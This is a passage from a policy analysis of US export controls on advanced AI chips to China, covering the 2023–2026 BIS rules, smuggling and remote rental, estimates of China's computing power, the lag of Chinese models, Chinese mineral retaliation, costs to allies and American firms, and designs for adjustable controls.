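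In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on TPP and performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the limit of 2,400 for chips with similar performance per square millimetre. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. But the H20 reads its memory about 20% faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than calculation speed when a trained model generates an answer. The 2023 rule therefore restricted the training of models much more than their use.

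### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers have to estimate smuggling indirectly. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were sent.

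*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to show how restricted chips reached China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Kondi also traced the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

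Renting was easier and generally legal. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by The Information and the New York Times, says that remote access became more popular after a US crackdown on smuggling about a year earlier. Renters could use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than anything Nvidia could legally ship to China. The Chinese developer Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. Some of the demand had moved abroad, so an official who looked only at smuggling might have wrongly thought that the controls were working better.

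The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by autumn 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in other countries (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). That was a little over a fifth of China's total, which the institute put at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, counting Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign rentals.

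### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect five weeks later. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

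The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review because it is well under the rule's limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory speed. It calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory runs at about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Case-by-case review applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

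Shipments to China are capped separately for each product, at half the American volume. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive up to 200,000. The cap therefore rises with American demand, which could grow quickly for reasons unrelated to security.

Besides the customer screening, the exporter has to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. The independent laboratory that tests each shipment can examine a sample instead of every chip.

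Case-by-case review also applies only to chips exported from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept a presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. They then incur a 25% tariff, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes as a way to collect the share of sales that Trump had said the government would receive.

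Actual shipments also depended on Beijing. In January, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s for a time, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In November, according to Parekh, Beijing was blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and on 17 November Nvidia announced it was halting all sales to China. Licence applications are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to count how many H200s arrived in between, and the cap shows only the most that exporters could have sent.

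### The November 2026 rule for rented computing

A company can rent a chip over the internet without taking possession of it, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers data centres anywhere in the world, and officials review applications case by case.

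"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that work together as a unified whole count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two linked buildings. The rule also covers chips that a data centre first used for other customers and later makes available to Chinese ones.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been about 2.7 times the limit. But DeepSeek says training V3 took around 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H100s could in principle supply in five months. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model as good as DeepSeek's from late 2024, though it would struggle to train one close to the current frontier.

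The 90-day deadline for existing services falls in mid-February 2027, and data centres that miss it risk restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

The rule makes two other changes that affect Chinese access:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
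- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to persuade a foreign factory that their designs aren't restricted AI chips. This makes it harder for them to have such chips made abroad.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, don't need a licence. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. Chinese developers could also get round the rule by renting through a proxy, which Parekh lists among their remaining options.

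The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipments.

There are early signs that the licensing requirement is affecting the market. Moonshot scrapped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Prices can fall for other reasons, though, and it is too soon to know how many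 licences BIS will grant.

As a rough baseline, the Institute for Progress forecast before the rule appeared that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If full enforcement of the rule ended all these rentals and nothing replaced them, China would have about 6 million, almost a third less than forecast but still 30% more than it had in 2026.

### How much computing power China has

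The most concrete public estimate for a single site comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study that used satellite pictures of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the campus's buildings to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and hence how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings with dense cooling had a capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, and they concluded that three of the four were operating.

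They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

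Huawei is also far behind Nvidia in total production. This comparison is useful because looking only at the largest sites could be misleading if China spreads its chips more widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. It puts Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying quantity by performance gives Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei.

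That ratio depends heavily on how analysts rate the chips. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at half an H100, while Cottier and Bye rate the older 910C at 0.76 of one. Cottier and Bye also rate the B300 at about 2.5 H100s, while the comparison by Somala and Bye implies about 3.5. With the Horinger ratings for the 910C and B300, the same production figures would give Nvidia a lead of about 13 times. The gap is very large either way, but a rule that changed automatically at a fixed ratio could give different results depending on which ratings officials used.

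Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. In the 2025 disagreement over Huawei's output, that total is much closer to the CSIS projection of 1.9 million than to the 200,000 given in congressional testimony. Officials who relied on the lower figure would have badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply.

Huawei's factories still face bottlenecks that the controls help explain. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines needed for the densest chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to higher output, and BIS has restricted exports of that memory to China since December 2024. These shortages are stronger evidence that the controls work than the size of the gap alone,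 because they can be linked to specific restrictions.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 closely linked chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Not every chip in such a large system can communicate at full speed, so Huawei gives neighbouring chips faster connections than distant ones. It is also bringing products forward, including the Ascend 960DT, a new chip for training models that is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Even so, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

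The gap seems to come mainly from a shortage of advanced chips rather than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Chinese data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China thus has over 40% as much capacity but, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, only about a sixteenth as much computing power for training AI. The comparison is rough because many data centres do ordinary computing rather than AI, and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ 15-fold.

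### How far behind Chinese models are

The American lead in AI models is much smaller than the lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress found that the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Researchers at DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to Parekh.

The lag of six and a half months is surprisingly short for a 16-fold disadvantage. If effective compute grew fourfold each year and both sides got new methods at the same time, that disadvantage would mean a lag of two years (ln 16 / ln 4), and the actual lag would correspond to a disadvantage of only about 2.1-fold. Chinese developers are therefore doing far better than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

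Part of the explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets Chinese companies benefit from computing power that American companies paid for. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible, which would mean that distillation narrows it by three to six months.

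Even nine months is well short of two years, so distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. The 16-fold figure compares whole countries, and the best-equipped Chinese company may be closer to its American rivals than China is to the United States. The measured gap also leaves out unreleased American models, such as the one at OpenAI. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer, the measured gap could shrink while the real gap grows.

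The shortage of chips may matter more from now on. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. With a 12-month gap, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to its lag if each new model still came equally close to the frontier.

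Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new restrictions on computing could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says can match models three or four times its size. If so, the company can do more with the chips it has, which would make the controls less effective.

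### What the gap can't show

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. China might have trailed anyway, since Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead before 2022, or it might have caught up sooner with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. A gap of six and a half months is consistent with both possibilities.

Subtracting the effects of other causes wouldn't solve this, because the controls influence some of them. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers well before 2022, but the controls gave it more reason to do so. It also turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the shortage is partly its own choice, though it might have accepted them if it trusted American supply. A researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of giving up work on training models. If they leave, China will lose talent partly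 because of the controls.

### Two readings of DeepSeek and Huawei

People who think the controls have failed point to how close DeepSeek's R1 came to a leading American model. Supporters reply that the company's H800s came through a loophole, which BIS didn't close until October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but weaker evidence of what a stricter rule could have achieved.

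DeepSeek's work with Huawei is just as ambiguous. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, and perhaps by 2027. Critics can argue that the controls gave Huawei a skilled partner and are helping it build an alternative to Nvidia's software. But Shan and Patel also observe that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. If it could get enough Nvidia chips, it would have less reason to have its engineers adapt its tools for Huawei's.

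Huawei's sales are open to the same disagreement. The company claims to have overtaken Nvidia in China, which looks like the protected market that critics warned about. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home. Huawei therefore isn't yet replacing what the controls withhold.

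Both readings could be right over different periods. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that the controls limit how much computing power China has, and weaker evidence that they have held back the quality of Chinese models. Whether they are also creating a stronger competitor depends on how much of Huawei's progress would have happened without them. Huawei had a strong motive to replace American technology from 2020, when Washington cut it off from TSMC, so the 2022 controls can't explain all of its progress.

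The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Moonshot depended heavily on foreign data centres, while companies with more chips in China stand to lose less computing power. American safeguards against distillation apply to all of them. If Moonshot falls behind those companies in 2027, the loss of computing power will be a more likely cause than the safeguards. If they all slow down together, the safeguards will be the more likely cause. With so few companies, one unusually good or bad model could distort the comparison.

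## The diplomatic and commercial costs

The chip controls have cost American companies sales, given China reasons to restrict minerals that other countries need, and strained relations with governments whose help the US government wants. Officials who may later loosen a control need to know which of these costs would end with it, because BIS can't bring back customers who have found other suppliers, even though it can restore a suspended licence rule in a day.

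### China's retaliation

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to exports to every country, so it hurt American allies too. Carmakers in several countries ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for about a week in May.

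In October Beijing added five more metals, along with the industrial diamonds and battery technology that AsiaOne mentions. It also announced a rule, much like the American foreign direct product rule, that would have required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value.

The dates suggest what each Chinese measure was answering:

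| Chinese measure | American action shortly before | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024: near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | 1 day |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | President Trump's tariffs on most of the world | 2 days |
| 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | The affiliates rule | 10 days |

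The April controls were probably an answer to the tariffs. They came five days before Washington told Nvidia, on 9 April, that the H20 would need a licence, so they can't have been a response to that requirement. So it would be a mistake to count the whole rare-earth dispute as a cost of the chip controls. The December ban has the clearest link to them. The October measures came ten days after the affiliates rule, which covered subsidiaries of listed companies in every industry, but they were so detailed that Beijing had probably prepared them earlier. The two governments later suspended the rule and the measures together, which is further evidence that Beijing saw them as connected.

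Beijing can lift its mineral controls as quickly as Washington can lift its chip controls, but using them has pushed the United States to develop other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Once American buyers have another source of magnets, a Chinese threat to cut off supply will be less effective.

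### Allies that make chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to do the same. The Japanese and Dutch controls took effect in July and September 2023, and until then those countries' companies could keep selling. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, though some of those machines filled older orders. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for restrictions on individual companies. After BIS listed a Chinese company, the revenues of its non-American suppliers went up.

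The Dutch and Japanese governments have since resisted some American requests, including a request to stop servicing older machines in China. They risk retaliation as well as lost business. In 2024 Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that Beijing could respond to new chip restrictions by cutting off Japan's supply of minerals.

An ally that joins the controls gives up sales and risks retaliation, mostly to protect an American lead in AI. If Washington then drops the controls in a trade deal, the ally has lost those sales and taken that risk for nothing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this is already a problem. In little more than a year, Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule, scrapped it, and opened the way for H200 sales, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan had to plan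 without knowing which policy would last.

### Partners that Washington didn't fully trust

The Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close allies buy American AI chips more or less freely. It put most other countries in a middle tier and capped how much computing power they could import. That tier included Switzerland, Israel and several members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that it would treat EU members differently from one another. American chip companies disliked it too. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) called the licensing requirements "onerous".

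The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so they lost few sales. But governments in the middle tier had learned that Washington might ration their supply of chips. Chatham House links the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which countries build AI systems under their own control, to this kind of unpredictability. Many of these projects run on Nvidia chips, so they don't seem to have hurt American chipmakers so far. The projects could become a bigger threat if another supplier can offer good chips in large numbers.

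The November 2026 rule affects fewer countries but goes further in one respect, because it requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The four South-East Asian governments reacted mildly:

- Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and began discussing the details with American officials, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.
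- Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared and would examine data centres more closely.
- Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment.
- Malaysia told its data centres to comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports.

Malaysia had acted before the rule appeared. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let the government monitor which chips data centres use. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies allegations of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. Malaysia responded by telling data centres not to serve any of the seven companies.

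These governments have good reason to cooperate even if they resent the rule. They need the chips, and the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor. Malaysia also has a lot to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre region, told Mustaffa that investors had become choosier but hadn't fled, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

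A former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the capacity companies had signed up for in South-East Asia "may not happen". That probably overstates the damage, because some of this capacity might never have been built under any rule. The same person explained that operators reserve much more electricity than they currently need, since a low price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

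The rule describes Brazil and four South-East Asian hubs as carrying a high risk of diversion to China, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that it never explains why Brazil belongs with the other four. The newsletter's best guess at the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. The rule could also delay purchases unrelated to China, such as a supercomputer for the federal government (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, 2026). President Lula's government was still assessing the effects a day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

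Because companies with American headquarters are exempt, a Brazilian cloud company needs a licence from Washington to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one. Even a government that wants to stop smuggling could see this as protection for American business.

### Losses at American firms

In April 2025 a new licence requirement for the H20 left Nvidia with chips it could no longer sell. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and for supplies it had agreed to buy. Without the requirement, the H20 would have brought in about 15% of that quarter's revenue.

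Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 2.6 times the figure for early 2025. In August it had forecast $108 billion for that quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. It makes the same assumption in its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

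Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. That would be about 11% of Nvidia's current revenue, but the loss from export controls is probably smaller, because as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer. The company's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which suggests it expects demand elsewhere to stay strong.

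The commercial cost of the controls depends on the returns to compute. If returns stay high, customers outside China will buy all the chips Nvidia can supply, and the controls will cost it little. If returns fall, demand will weaken, and the lost Chinese sales will cost Nvidia much more. The controls also achieve the least if returns fall, which strengthens the case for being able to loosen them.

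Equipment makers are less able to offset lost Chinese sales with growth elsewhere, because Chinese factories have been among their largest customers. Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2–2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Applied Materials expected to lose about $600 million in its 2026 financial year from the affiliates rule, but BIS suspended that rule within weeks, so the company probably avoided most of that loss.

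Crosignani and colleagues, working with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made the most careful academic estimate. They recorded when BIS put Chinese companies, universities and institutes on its restricted lists, then used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. Their share-price sample covered 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. They compared each supplier's share price with what broader market movements would predict, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. The shares lost an extra 2.5% on average, or $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total.

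They also followed suppliers from three years before a listing to three years after it, and compared them with similar-sized companies in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers broke off 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS hadn't listed, and started 60–68% fewer new ones in China. Suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed companies. They didn't replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, but their investment didn't fall significantly.

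The $130 billion measures a fall in the suppliers' market value, which reflects investors' fear of future restrictions as well as lost sales. It covers restrictions on particular companies, such as Huawei, and nearly all of it predates the country-wide rules of October 2022, so it isn't an estimate of what the chip controls have cost. The three-year results may be a little too high, because the main sample left out 17 suppliers whose share price hadn't fallen most at the first listing. Adding them back made the results noisier but didn't change the overall pattern.

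A follow-up study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that investors bore some of the cost too. Mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse.

### How much of China's chip drive the controls caused

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers partly with Chinese ones. This is good evidence that export controls create customers for Chinese industry. It doesn't show how much larger the industry is as a result, because the Chinese government was already funding its growth.

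China's main government chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. By this rough estimate, the trend from before 2022 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the third round.

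That calculation probably understates the effect of American policy, because the 2019 round came after Washington had restricted the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. Someone who counts only the 2014 round as independent of American pressure would attribute up to 60% of the 2024 round to the controls. The Big Fund is also only part of Chinese spending, alongside money from local governments, banks and the chip companies themselves.

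The controls may have helped Huawei more by raising demand for its chips than by prompting subsidies. Beijing could pay Huawei to design AI chips before 2022, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with familiar software. Once they couldn't buy the best American chips, they had to help Huawei fix its products. Loosening the controls might not reverse this, because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying even the American chips that Washington allows. A fair estimate of the harm would count only how many years sooner Huawei progressed because of the controls.

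### Taiwan

The ICLE brief warns that the controls weaken a deterrent to war over Taiwan, and a rough calculation shows how much that could cost. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion. If the controls raised the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points a year, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year. At 0.5 percentage points it would be $50 billion a year, which is Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market for AI chips.

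Nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of war, and the controls could reduce that risk. If AI makes armies much more effective, a Chinese government with less computing power might be less confident of winning. China also still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, such as those in phones and cars, so the controls remove only part of its reason for restraint.

China's chip programme would probably have weakened the deterrent anyway. Since 2014 Beijing has spent heavily to replace foreign suppliers, and in 2026 it turned away American-designed chips made in Taiwan. It may not stay dependent for long even if Washington allows sales. The deterrence argument for allowing sales is strongest for the next few years, when China could still buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips and doesn't yet have good substitutes. Those are also the years when people who expect high returns to compute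 most want to restrict sales. The risk of war therefore matters to the choice of policy, but it doesn't clearly favour either side.

### Which costs outlast the rule

Suspending a control would end some of its costs and leave others:

| Cost | What a suspension could restore | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Lost chip sales | New sales, if Beijing allows them | Past losses and unsold stock |
| Chinese mineral controls | Supplies, if Beijing suspends its rules too | Spending on new mines and magnet factories |
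| Broken business relationships | Permission to trade | Customers' ties to their new suppliers |
| A stronger Chinese chip industry | Some competition from American chips | Factories, trained engineers and software |
| Allies' doubts about American policy | Very little | Reluctance to join the next control |

These lasting costs make it risky to impose a broad control on the assumption that a later government can repeal it. They are also a reason to be careful with countries that aren't the target. Even if Washington withdrew the November 2026 licence requirement for Brazil, Brazilian officials would remember that their country had been on the list.

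Changing the rule repeatedly adds its own costs. Nvidia lost permission to sell its H20 chip in China in April 2025 and took a $4.5 billion charge, equal to almost two months of H20 sales at the rate it had expected that quarter. It regained permission that summer. Chinese buyers also learned that Washington could cut off a chip they had built their systems around, which made Huawei's chips more attractive even when they were worse.

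Suppose that loosening a rule brings a benefit of b each month and that every change costs R. If officials loosen the rule and tighten it again after m months, they come out ahead only if

b × m > 2R

If each change costs as much as four months of benefits, loosening is worthwhile only if it lasts more than eight months. Officials shouldn't respond to a signal that could easily reverse sooner. A change that companies expect will usually have a lower R than a surprise, because they have time to run down stocks and adjust contracts.

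### Should the controls be for sale?

Supporters of bargaining can point out that the controls lose value as Huawei improves. If Washington will lose this leverage anyway, it should trade it for something while China still wants American technology. Shortages of rare earths can close American factories within weeks, while the benefit of a chip control may take years to appear. Even someone who strongly supports the other controls could see a benefit in trading away a rule that does little for security.

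Opponents reply that a security rule loses its justification once exporters can pay for an exception, since giving the government 15% of the proceeds doesn't make a dangerous chip sale to China safe. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application, so Congress evidently didn't want licences to raise revenue. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with.

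Bargaining can also encourage more retaliation. Beijing announced its wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, and within about a month Washington had suspended the affiliates rule. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the threat had worked and was worth repeating when they want something else. But if Washington refused to bargain, it would have to put up with the shortages until it had other suppliers, which could take years.

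A sensible test of a deal is whether both sides could take back what they give. Under the deal over the affiliates rule and the October mineral controls, each government could restore its rule if the other broke the agreement. Exchanging advanced chips for mineral licences would be much more one-sided, because the chips would keep running in China for years after Beijing stopped issuing the licences. Access to rented computing would be easier to withdraw than chips.

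The controls that Beijing would concede most to remove may also be the ones that Washington should be least willing to trade away. Beijing told companies to avoid H200s unless they needed them, so permission to buy more probably wouldn't win a large concession. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted Washington to ease its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. This memory appears to be Huawei's main bottleneck. Easing those restrictions would worry people who expect high returns to compute, because China would get more AI chips. It should also worry people who expect low returns and oppose the controls mainly because they fear a strong Chinese competitor.

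## Comparing designs for a control that can be adjusted

The United States can tighten or loosen its controls on chips, memory, rented computing and chipmaking equipment separately. The value of each control depends on whether adding computing power keeps producing large gains in AI capability and on how fast Chinese chipmaking improves.

| Design | If returns stay steep | If returns flatten | If Chinese chipmaking is slow | If Chinese chipmaking is fast |
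|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance limit | Protects less each year as methods improve | Costs sales for little benefit | Keeps better chips out | Falls below what China makes itself |
| Limit that trails the best American chip | Gives China a share of American progress | Keeps most sales | Supplies chips China couldn't make | Helps American companies compete |
| Limit set at China's best volume chip | Keeps better chips out, but not large numbers | Allows some sales | Stays low | Rises with Chinese chips |
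| Cap on total quantity | Preserves a relative lead | Blocks fairly harmless sales | Leaves room for exports | Cuts exports off |
| Rented computing that officials can cut off | Works if they act in time | Keeps customers | Gives Washington leverage | Gives it little leverage |
| Equipment controls | Pay off if the contest lasts years | Still hold back a competitor | Are probably working | Are failing or came too late |

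### Limits on quality

A fixed limit is easy to apply because officials can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications, but it can soon be out of date. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). That puts the 910C's TPP at about 12,000, two and a half times the 4,800 at which the United States requires a licence. Someone who doubts the returns to scale could call the limit obsolete, but someone who believes in them could reply that China can't make enough 910Cs, so every extra American chip still helps China.

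Some officials and exporters prefer a limit that trails the best American chips. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes that American companies wait a fixed 6 or 12 months before taking Chinese orders for a new chip. American customers could order first, and chipmakers wouldn't have to design special versions for China. Blacklisted organisations could buy nothing.

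The wait wouldn't hold China back much. If the best chip's performance doubles every two years, a 12-month wait leaves Chinese buyers with chips about 71% as fast as the newest, and a 6-month wait with chips about 84% as fast.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead tie the limit to the best chip that China makes in commercially relevant quantities, so that Huawei couldn't raise it with a prototype. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, had proposed something similar in a letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). He would allow exports of chips that are at most marginally better than China's best, judged by processing power, performance density, connection speed and memory speed.

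This design lets American companies compete with Huawei without giving China the benefit of faster American progress, but it still needs an agreed rating. Epoch AI has rated the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and the newer Ascend 950 at 0.5, so the limit could be about 12,000 or 7,900 depending on which chip officials treated as China's best.

### Limits on quantity

China could also buy millions of chips that are each no better than its own. Moolenaar called this "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and proposed capping China's total compute at a tenth of America's. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1 in America's favor.

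If effective compute grows fourfold a year, then by the earlier formula, lowering the compute ratio from 10:1 to 8:1 would shorten China's lag by about two months. Lowering it from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lag by 14 months. Small changes in the ratio are therefore fairly safe, but they're hard to carry out because nobody knows the current ratio.

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If officials believed it was 12 to 1 and aimed for 8 to 1, they would license exports equal to 1/8 − 1/12, or about 4%, of the American total. If the true ratio was 9 to 1, that would be three times the amount needed to reach 8 to 1, and the ratio would fall to about 6.5 to 1. Under Moolenaar's limit, China could buy another 2.8 million H100-equivalents if the ratio was about 16 to 1, as the Institute for Progress later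 estimated, but none if it was 9 to 1.

A quantity cap and a quality limit tied to Chinese chips react in opposite ways to Chinese progress. As Huawei's chips improve, the quality limit rises and American companies may sell better chips. But Huawei's output counts towards China's total under the quantity cap, so as that output grows, American companies may sell fewer. People who believe in high returns to scale would accept this because they think every extra chip matters. Doubters would object that the cap shuts out American companies just when Chinese customers have an alternative.

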